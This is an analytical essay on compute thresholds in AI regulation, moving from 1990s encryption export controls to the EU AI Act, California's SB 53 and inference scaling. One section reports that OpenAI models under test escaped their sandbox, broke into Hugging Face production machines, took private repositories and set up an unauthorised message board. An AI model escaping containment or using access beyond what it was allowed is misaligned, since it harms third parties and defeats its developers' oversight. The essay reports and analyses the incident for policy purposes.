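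Freeh conceded that strong encryption products existed abroad but called them "not ubiquitous", since foreign suppliers had not built them into basic operating systems and applications. Crowell made the same distinction in a passage quoted in *Re: excerpt from William P. Crowell* (1997), under a heading that described encryption as available but not widely used. On this view, controls could work by keeping strong encryption from becoming the default, even if a determined buyer could always find it. Goldberg agreed that the restrictions had slowed the spread of strong security, and complained that this affected Americans as well as foreigners. The controls probably gave intelligence agencies some extra time but left ordinary users less secure.

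Freeh also rejected the argument that "the genie is out of the bottle". He argued that if key escrow became the worldwide standard, most criminals would use it too, because they need to communicate with banks and other legitimate organisations. His argument depended on companies and foreign governments adopting escrow together. He could cite European plans for a similar system, but most American companies refused to adopt escrow, and by the end of 1998 the Bureau had stopped demanding commitments from them.

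### Export-grade settings after repeal

To comply with the limits, developers had built a weak export mode into the software that protects web connections, alongside the strong mode for American users. The weak mode also restricted key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key. Attackers can use known mathematical shortcuts against the usual methods of key exchange, so these methods need much longer numbers than ciphers do. The export-grade versions used 512 bits. Clayton reports that by 2001 researchers had broken a 512-bit key of this kind with 292 computers and a Cray in a little over seven months.

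The 2000 rule let companies lengthen the keys in approved products without another review, but many left the old export-grade mode in place for compatibility. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks that exploited it, FREAK and Logjam. An attacker able to interfere with a connection could force it down to export-grade key exchange, even when the browser and the website both supported much stronger keys. FREAK affected RSA key exchange and Logjam affected Diffie-Hellman, another common method. Computers were by then fast enough for an attacker to break the 512-bit keys at modest cost and then read or alter the traffic.

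The researchers demonstrated the weakness but did not establish how often anyone had used it. Browser makers and website operators had to update their software to refuse the short keys, fifteen years after the government stopped requiring such keys in exported products. The weakness also exposed users in the United States, where the export limits had never applied.

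## Training-compute thresholds in law

In October 2023 the United States again wrote a fixed amount of computing power into its technology rules. The MTOPS limits of the 1990s had applied to a computer's speed, while the new threshold of 10^26 operations applied to the total computing used to train an AI model. The European Union and California have since put training-compute thresholds into statutes. By late 2026 people in the industry disagreed about whether such thresholds covered too much or too little. David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said a threshold of 10^25 would burden small companies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 operations.

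### What the thresholds trigger

The table gives the threshold and main duties under three instruments. Heim and Koessler describe the first two. The third row follows National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

| Instrument | Models covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Above 10^26 operations | Tell the government about current and planned training, share the results of safety tests, report on the security of the model's weights |
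| EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents, give whistleblowers a way to raise concerns |

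The executive order also required companies to report any computing cluster they owned above a certain speed, whether or not they used it for training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of harm on the scale of a whole society, but a company can still argue that its model is an exception.

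SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses compute to define both the models it covers and the developers it regulates. A foundation model (a broadly trained model that can serve many purposes) becomes a "frontier model" above 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer". Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Each violation can cost them up to $1 million.

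The compute threshold became more important as SB 53 moved through the legislature. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the sponsors narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General make adjustments by regulation.

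California's SB 53 inspired New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53. All three laws require developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to also require outside safety auditors.

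### Compute as a first filter

Under the export rules of the 1990s, a computer's MTOPS rating could decide whether an exporter needed a licence. Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to decide much less. Under their proposal, a developer whose model crosses the threshold notifies the regulator and pays to test what the model can do and what risks it poses. The test results, not the compute figure, then determine which safeguards the developer needs. Heim and Koessler accept that a regulator might also impose some safeguards based on compute alone as a precaution, provided it can lift them later. They found that the executive order and the AI Act mostly used compute in this limited way.

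Policymakers preferred training compute to other measures largely because it can be estimated before a model is trained. Capability tests are a better measure of risk, but nobody can run them until the model exists. The number of users is also relevant, but it isn't known until after release. Training costs also rise with compute, so a threshold tends to spare developers with small budgets without anyone having to inspect their accounts.

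Heim and Koessler also argued that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that trains with less compute to stay below it will generally end up with a weaker, less concerning model. This holds for a given model design and training method, but a developer that finds a better method can cut its compute without losing capability. Heim and Koessler classed this as gradual technical progress, not evasion. The distinction is fair to the developer, but in both cases the model falls below the threshold and the regulator no longer sees it.

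Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler, who summarise her paper, thought she had raised some relevant problems but had paid too little attention to what thresholds are for and had described the existing rules inaccurately.

Their reply answers the objection that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk better than it answers Hooker's objection that thresholds go out of date. If a threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to run some tests, which is a limited burden. If a dangerous model is below the threshold, its developer has no duty to notify anyone or test anything, so the regulator may not learn of the mistake until something goes wrong. A crude first filter is therefore acceptable only while nearly all dangerous models are above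 the threshold, and Hooker warned that this might not last.

### Which operations count

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, which such rules cover, explained why total training compute had become harder to define and less informative.

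Part of the problem is that some operations add far more capability than others. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI had given o1 extra training in working through problems step by step. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of a mathematics test. Epoch AI estimated that the extra training used less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would hardly have changed the scores.

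OpenAI has not published these compute figures or confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o, so the comparison depends on Epoch AI's best guesses. Some of the improvement also came from o1 using more inference compute per question. In a second example, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. A regulator who included the reinforcement learning would record about 20 per cent more training compute, a figure that would not show how much the model had improved at mathematics.

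Heim and Koessler advised leaving post-training out of the compute count, partly because it usually took only about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. The largest share they knew of was about 14 per cent, apart from one small robotics model. Epoch AI reported that by 2025 compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four to five times a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up in roughly four to seven months. Growth that fast has to slow once reasoning training takes up much of a company's computing capacity, but even a short period of it would make the 1 per cent figure useless.

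Their other objections, that re-measuring every fine-tuned version is impractical and that scaling laws give no basis for a combined total, have held up better. Epoch AI agrees that researchers know little about how much each newer use of compute contributes. This is an argument against relying on the sum, but it applies equally to counting only pre-training.

Developers also spend compute on work that is not clearly part of training the model. One example is synthetic data, which one model generates so that another can train on it. Generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute budget, a share Epoch AI describes as relatively extreme. Building a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning, may require a company to generate and assess millions of answers. OpenAI researchers partly credited a strong reward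 model for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In distillation, a weaker model trains on a stronger model's outputs. The company may have spent a great deal of compute on the stronger model, but existing policies typically count only the compute used to train the weaker one.

The rules differ on which compute counts toward the threshold. On Epoch AI's reading, the executive order counted compute used for pre-training and post-training but not for generating synthetic data. An explanatory recital in the AI Act suggests counting compute from all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Epoch AI found that existing rules did not count compute used for reward models.

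These differences could decide whether a law applies. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, 1.5 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data and 0.5 × 10^25 on a reward model. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but the model falls below a threshold of 10^26 if the synthetic data isn't counted.

| What the regulator counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
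| Pre-training only | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same, plus the reward model | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of measurement mattered little, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing fourfold a year. The largest total in the table is less than twice the smallest, and growth at that rate would make up the difference in under six months. The choice of method therefore matters little for picking out models far above the threshold, but a company whose model is close to it still needs to know how to count the compute.

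A legislature could define how to count training compute, but it would have to revise the definition as well as the threshold, because developers keep finding new uses for compute. The developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to generate training environments, including tasks, tools and scoring rules. Companies also use models to filter and improve their data. Epoch AI concluded that periodic updates to the threshold would probably not be enough, although they might have been if more efficient pre-training were the only change.

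### The effect of better methods

More efficient training would have gradually made the thresholds outdated even if everyone had agreed on how to count training compute. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold each year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^26 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three years later. With a sixfold yearly improvement, it would take 10^26 / 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

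Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of a doubling every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Threefold a year is slightly faster than the central estimate, and sixfold is near the fast end of the interval. The table applies both rates, and the slow end of 1.8-fold, to a capability that initially took 10^26 FLOP.

| Time elapsed | At 1.8-fold a year | At 3-fold a year | At 6-fold a year |
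|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After three years the slow and fast estimates differ by a factor of 37. If a capability needed 10^26 FLOP with the methods of October 2023, when the White House chose that figure, a sixfold improvement each year would let a developer reach it with less than 10^25, the EU's threshold, by early 2025. At threefold a year this would happen in late 2025, and at 1.8-fold not until autumn 2027. A legislature that wanted to revise a threshold on a fixed schedule would not know whether to do so every year or every four years.

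The estimate also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out gains from better post-training, which a developer can combine with those from more efficient pre-training. The rate for a particular ability, such as writing software, could be well above or below the average for language models as a whole.

Researchers sometimes correct for this by calculating effective compute, which multiplies the operations a developer used by the improvement in methods since a reference year. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would be equivalent to about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in late 2023. That run would use half of California's threshold, although the same performance in 2023 would have taken about fourteen times the threshold. Heim and Koessler considered effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. A regulator who used it would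 first have to settle on a rate of improvement.

### Too many models or too few

Officials in the 1990s argued about how quickly to raise the MTOPS limit, but hardly anyone thought it should go down. The direction is less obvious for training-compute thresholds, and Heim and Koessler gave reasons for moving them either way. A reason to lower a threshold is that better methods let developers train stronger models with less compute. Reasons to raise it are that cheaper computing brings more small developers above a fixed threshold, and that experience may show many of the models there pose little risk.

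A compute threshold can also cover weak models while exempting strong ones. With the money now available for AI, a company could cross 10^25 with a mediocre model trained inefficiently, while a more skilled competitor kept a much stronger one below 10^26. Raising the threshold would exempt more strong models and lowering it would cover more weak ones, so reducing both errors requires another test or a better proxy.

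The debate in late 2026 gives some evidence on both predictions. McCandlish, who also co-authored the 2020 scaling-laws paper by Kaplan and colleagues, wrote in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic produced in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Claude is Anthropic's main line of models and among the most capable available. If he is right, the threshold the White House chose in 2023 to identify unusually powerful future models did not cover most of the models a leading company made three years later.

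McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, and his figures come from the company itself. He also said "most", so some models may be above 10^26. Under SB 53, training even one such model makes a company a frontier developer, so Anthropic could still have to publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. The act would not require it to report incidents involving its smaller models.

David Sacks said on 30 November that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He was responding to a call for federal safety legislation by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Sacks argued that small firms and independent developers would have to comply with rules meant for much more advanced systems, and that large companies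 could absorb the costs more easily.

The long-run trend makes his figure plausible for the largest runs. At fourfold growth a year, training compute rises a hundredfold in about 40 months. If the largest runs reach 10^27 in November 2026, they would have been at about 10^25 in mid-2023, when the EU was negotiating its act. But the trend is weak evidence about any particular model, and companies do not have to publish their totals.

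Both men could be right, because Sacks was talking about the leading models and McCandlish about most of one company's models, which could include smaller ones produced by distillation. They may also have counted different things, and an outsider cannot settle the question from what they published. Heim and Koessler valued training compute partly because outsiders, such as the cloud companies that supply the chips, could verify it. No outside body has published verified totals here, so legislators have had to choose between 10^25 and 10^26 by relying on claims from people with an interest in the answer.

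### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish also cited *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that California published in November 2026. In his paraphrase, the report found that a serious incident fell outside the scope of SB 53 because of the 10^26 threshold. That would be a real case of the failure Hooker had warned about, but public accounts of the incident support a different explanation at least as well.

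In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

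SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the local news site Mission Local. Snow was referring to the threshold for reporting critical safety incidents, which depends on what happened as well as on which model was involved, and not to a training-compute threshold.

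According to National Law Review, a critical safety incident can be unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around safety controls. Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face attack. Forkast, a trade publication, blamed the reporting gap on this definition and did not mention compute. The provision on deception is the closest match, since OpenAI's models had evaded the company's controls and set up an unauthorised message board. The Institute for Law & AI found it "far from clear" whether the California, New York or Illinois law required a report.

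The compute threshold could also have exempted the attack from reporting. LexBlog points out that developers do not have to report incidents involving foundation models too small to count as frontier models. OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an internal research model, which it described as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model that took part. The comparison does not include the number of operations used to train either model, so it does not show whether either was below 10^26.

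Without the training-compute totals for both models, the attack is weak evidence that the 10^26 threshold was too high. If both models were above it, the incident is not evidence against the threshold, and the state should change its definition of an incident. If both were below it, a better definition would not have been enough, because the act would still not have required OpenAI to report what the models did.

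The recommendations in California's report mostly address other weaknesses. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists wider incident reporting, a reporting deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, and independent testing, but no new compute threshold. The state would also require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This differs from training compute, and a company could use a great deal of compute this way without training any single model above 10^26.

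*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) describes the same standards as duties for major developers. The recommendations are not binding. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to put them into effect. The legislature would then have to decide which companies the standards cover.

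### Adding a test of company size

Anthropic proposes to address the problem of scope by combining compute with financial tests. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, would apply only to developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded company that had not yet sold much. Anthropic has since shared a draft bill based on the framework with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

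These tests address much of Sacks's objection. A small firm that trained a model above 10^25 would be exempt unless it also exceeded one of the financial limits. Legislators could therefore lower the compute threshold to cover strong models trained efficiently, without covering every startup. Sacks's criticism still applies to any law that uses 10^25 alone. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, since its bill would override some state laws on incident reporting and outside evaluation.

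Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, also relies on company size. Thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* noted that its full licensing scheme would apply only above very large revenue and AI-spending thresholds. Epoch AI had suggested regulating organisations as one way to avoid arguments about which operations to count. A company's total AI spending includes what it spends on reward models, synthetic data and failed experiments, however it classifies them.

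Financial tests also rest on a technical assumption, that only rich companies can build dangerous models. In the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

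## Reasoning models and compute spent on inference

Training-compute thresholds do not count the compute used to run a finished model. This mattered less when using more compute at that stage did little to improve the answers. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. The model's scores on a hard mathematics competition rose steadily as it used more compute on each problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that works similarly.

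### How more inference produces better answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. The simplest way to use more compute is to let the model write more. A model that writes out its steps can build on earlier ones, correct a mistake, or drop an approach that isn't working. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling.

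In parallel scaling, the model attempts the same problem many times and a person or program selects one answer. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts is right is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 40 per cent for ten attempts and 92 per cent for fifty. The person or program must still identify a correct answer. For computer code, a program can run and test each attempt. Taking the most common answer requires no such test, but when only one attempt in twenty is right, the most common answer may well be wrong.

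Search combines the two methods. Software follows several lines of reasoning, scores the partial results and gives more compute to the promising ones. Game-playing programs have long worked this way. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by Oxford University researcher Toby Ord, cites AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Its neural network alone had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Adding search raised the rating to 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s.

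### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

With reinforcement learning, developers teach a model to use extra tokens well. They give it a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with a set of tests, and have it write many attempts. A program marks each attempt right or wrong. Developers then adjust the weights to make the reasoning in successful attempts more likely, and repeat the process with the improved model. Much of this training is itself inference, because the model may write thousands of tokens for each mark it receives.

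Reinforcement learning is a less efficient way to learn than pre-training, which corrects the model at every token. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation. He also compares the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using a hundred times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33 to 66 per cent, while using a hundred times as much for inference raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. At those rates, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

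Companies could manage such increases at first because reinforcement learning used so little compute. If pre-training takes 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning takes 0.01, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 units to 1.1, or 9 per cent. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11. Ord concluded in November 2025 that the gains available from reinforcement learning for little extra compute were nearly over.

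Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says the 10,000-fold estimate is based on limited data. It cites a much smaller-scale study in which one reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as fast as another. If developers have found better methods since o1, the old charts no longer show how much improvement they get for what they spend.

Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers better at the same length and lets the model benefit from writing longer ones. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate these two effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumed it was built on.

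| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These results cover one pair of models on mathematics and science questions with definite answers. Two Epoch AI researchers had used the same data to attribute about half the gain to each effect, but Ord pointed out that their "no-thinking" version still wrote answers about twice as long as the base model's.

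The split between training and inference compute matters because a model is trained once but uses inference compute every time it answers. On MATH level 5, the longest answers took about 30 times as many tokens. Ord's round numbers for a model of GPT-4's class are a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and inference takes about two. By these figures, inference would use as much compute as training after about 30 billion answers, or after 300 million if each answer ran to 100,000 tokens.

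### Trading training compute for inference

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, measured how much inference can replace training. He did the work as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), using public test results and estimates of training compute. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. A tenth of the training compute therefore required about 14 times as many tokens. (He gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold, but his token counts work out at 1.2.)

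The difference in operations is probably smaller, because a model trained with less compute tends to have fewer parameters and so uses fewer operations per token. If developers had increased model size and training data equally, the smaller model would have about a third as many parameters, and 14 times the tokens would take between four and five times the operations.

Ord had used a similar exchange rate to argue that inference could make training-compute thresholds ineffective. His rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. A 10,000-fold increase in inference would then match a 625-fold (5^4) increase in pre-training, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla's measurements support this rate, but he doubts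 it would hold over a 10,000-fold increase, because scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens in every period he examined.

Ord acknowledged such plateaus but thought researchers were quickly pushing them back. Ruiloba Portilla's data partly support this, since the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time. He also looked only at single runs of each test, which leaves out repeated sampling with selection.

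The rate also doesn't apply equally to every task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which used about nine times as much training compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. Most of his tests have answers that a program can check, so they provide little evidence about work such as drafting a strategy or judging an argument, where a model can produce a hundred versions and nobody can reliably tell which is best.

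### Ord's argument

Ord started from reports in late 2024 that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. He expected companies to put more compute into inference instead, and argued that the consequences for governance would depend on where they used it.

One possibility is that developers spend the extra inference compute at deployment, so users pay for the added capability each time they run the model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1 per cent as many. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than employing those people, which would give governments and safety researchers time to study the systems before employers adopt them. Stolen or freely downloaded weights would be worth less, because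 whoever had them would still have to pay for inference. Inference is also easier than training to divide among separate sites, so companies would need giant data centres less, and governments could learn less by monitoring those centres.

Companies could instead use inference compute during training. A developer could have a model reason at great length, keep the best results, and train a new model to produce them without the long reasoning. It could then repeat the process with the new model, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. The finished model would be cheap to run, so anyone who obtained its weights would get most of its ability, and the first human-level systems might be cheap to run from the start. This compute would count towards a training threshold. But by Ord's reading of the EU AI Act, the Act's duties start only when a company puts the model on the European market, so a company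 could keep a much stronger model for its own use without telling anyone. Legal scholars disagree about this. Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* cites an analysis that found the Act covers internal use, with narrow exceptions.

### The predictions against the evidence

Ord was right that growth in training compute had slowed, at least for a time. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first in its series to use less than the model before it. Making models larger had not necessarily stopped improving them, though. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, projected a trend from eight Llama 3 models of different sizes and found that GPT-4.5 matched or beat it. Epoch AI attributes the slowdown to companies finding a cheaper way to improve models. It roughly estimates that reasoning techniques let OpenAI get for $22 million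 of training what would otherwise have cost about $200 million. Epoch AI expected growth to resume with the next generation, and Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP for the leading models of late 2026 would fit that, if it is correct.

New capabilities have been expensive at first, but their price has fallen quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that prices generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Governments might get a year or two of the warning that Ord hoped for.

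Estimates of how fast the cost of running models is falling vary a great deal. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is that the cost of running a standard group of tests falls 73-fold each year, though small, cheap models often do better on tests than in practice. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that models use more compute partly because they now complete larger tasks. Human workers also charge more for larger tasks, so a rising cost per task does not show that AI is becoming expensive relative to human labour. Companies may not pass on all their savings. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported that developers had been keeping prices low to attract users and might raise them before selling shares to the public.

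Ord's point about the number of copies holds for a fixed supply of chips, but the supply has kept growing. A report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. That estimate covers everyone's chips, while Ord asked what one developer could run on the day it finished a model. The same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models, so open weights still matter despite the cost of inference.

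Ord had already softened that prediction in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version published in October, writing that inference scaling would only "somewhat" reduce the importance of weights. A person who wants a few answers, for example on how to obtain a chemical weapon, can afford to spend heavily on each one, so inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough for that person. Governments worry most about this case, and here the revised argument leads to the opposite conclusion from the original.

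Richer users did get better answers, as Ord expected. By early 2025 OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects a chip shortage to push the price of frontier models up further while everyday users move to smaller ones. Ord also thought that room might open up for smaller companies, but there is less sign of that. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year, and that Anthropic was growing faster. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earned about a tenth as much from AI as those two companies.

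His prediction about data centres looks weakest. xAI trained Grok 4, a reasoning model released in July 2025, on 200,000 chips at one site. Epoch AI observed that companies kept building large clusters even while training runs grew slowly. Inference may be easy to spread across many sites, but companies still want big sites for training.

Ord first wrote that inference scaling would break training-compute thresholds, but the revised report says that it complicates them. The change was justified. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens, so the most capable systems are still likely to be above a threshold. A smaller model can still reach the ability that a threshold was meant to catch, but later and at more expense per answer.

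Companies also moved a great deal of inference into training. xAI's launch chart suggested that Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord puts the reinforcement learning at about 10^26 FLOP, which alone would roughly equal California's threshold, although he saw little improvement in performance from it. He also noted that no company had visibly made the full AlphaGo Zero cycle work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the conditions for it are in place, because models are getting smaller for the amount of training they receive and inference is getting cheaper. Companies would make these changes anyway to serve customers at lower cost, so these trends are weak evidence that anyone is running the cycle.

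The evidence is firmer that developers spend heavily on inference for their own research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling about every month. This inference improves future models but isn't part of any training run, so neither a training threshold nor a rule about services sold to the public would cover it.

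### Bringing inference into the rules

The most direct fix would be to add inference compute to the total. The difficulty, according to Forethought's essay, is that a training threshold applies to the model itself, while a combined threshold would depend on how each customer used it. The same model could be below the limit for one customer and above it for another, and the developer would not know before release how much inference compute customers would use.

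As an alternative, Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold, so that a law would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP and also models above 10^24 FLOP that developers have trained to benefit from heavy inference. Developers could still calculate in advance whether their compute exceeded a threshold, but officials would have to define which post-training counts. Ord acknowledges that this would add complexity and make the boundary less clear. The lower threshold would also cover many models, now that most leading developers make reasoning models. By the training estimates Ruiloba Portilla uses, gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, would be above the lower threshold at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-20b would be below it at about 5 × 10^23.

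MIRI's governance team has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would set a separate limit for post-training, prohibiting any run above 10^23 FLOP. If an ordinary law used a post-training limit to select which models to regulate, it would have a familiar weakness, because how much a developer gains from a given amount of reinforcement learning depends heavily on the method it uses.

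Regulators could instead leave the threshold alone and change the tests. *The Inference Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes how a safety test run at one inference budget can miss abilities that appear when the model reasons for longer. It proposes tests that account for the budget. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to consider inference compute. Ord also says that the AI Act lets officials classify a model by its capabilities, while California's SB 53 does not.

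Such tests are expensive, and a motivated user may spend more than the testers did. They can also go out of date as researchers find ways to use larger budgets. A developer could repeat them, and falling inference costs would make this cheaper. Better tests would still miss a small model that performs like a large one, unless the law also set a lower threshold or gave officials some other way to choose models.

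The remaining proposals put duties on whoever runs the model. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that companies already sell or use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. Cloud companies could verify their customers' identities and keep records, as some proposals would require for large training runs. This would be much harder for inference, because a training customer books a long job, while inference arrives as millions of small automated requests that a determined user can divide among many accounts. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes much further on privacy.

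In his ratings, Ansari assumes that the company cooperates and that users have low or medium skill. He rates none of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against a state that runs its own models. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the weights, and rules for cloud companies do not apply to people who run open models on their own machines. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second reviewer rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari.

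*The Inference Gap* recommends that companies in regulated fields keep a log of each model's written reasoning, which investigators could use to review what led to a harmful action. But *The Inference Gap* also warns that a model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of how it reached its answer, so a harmless-looking log would not clear the model.

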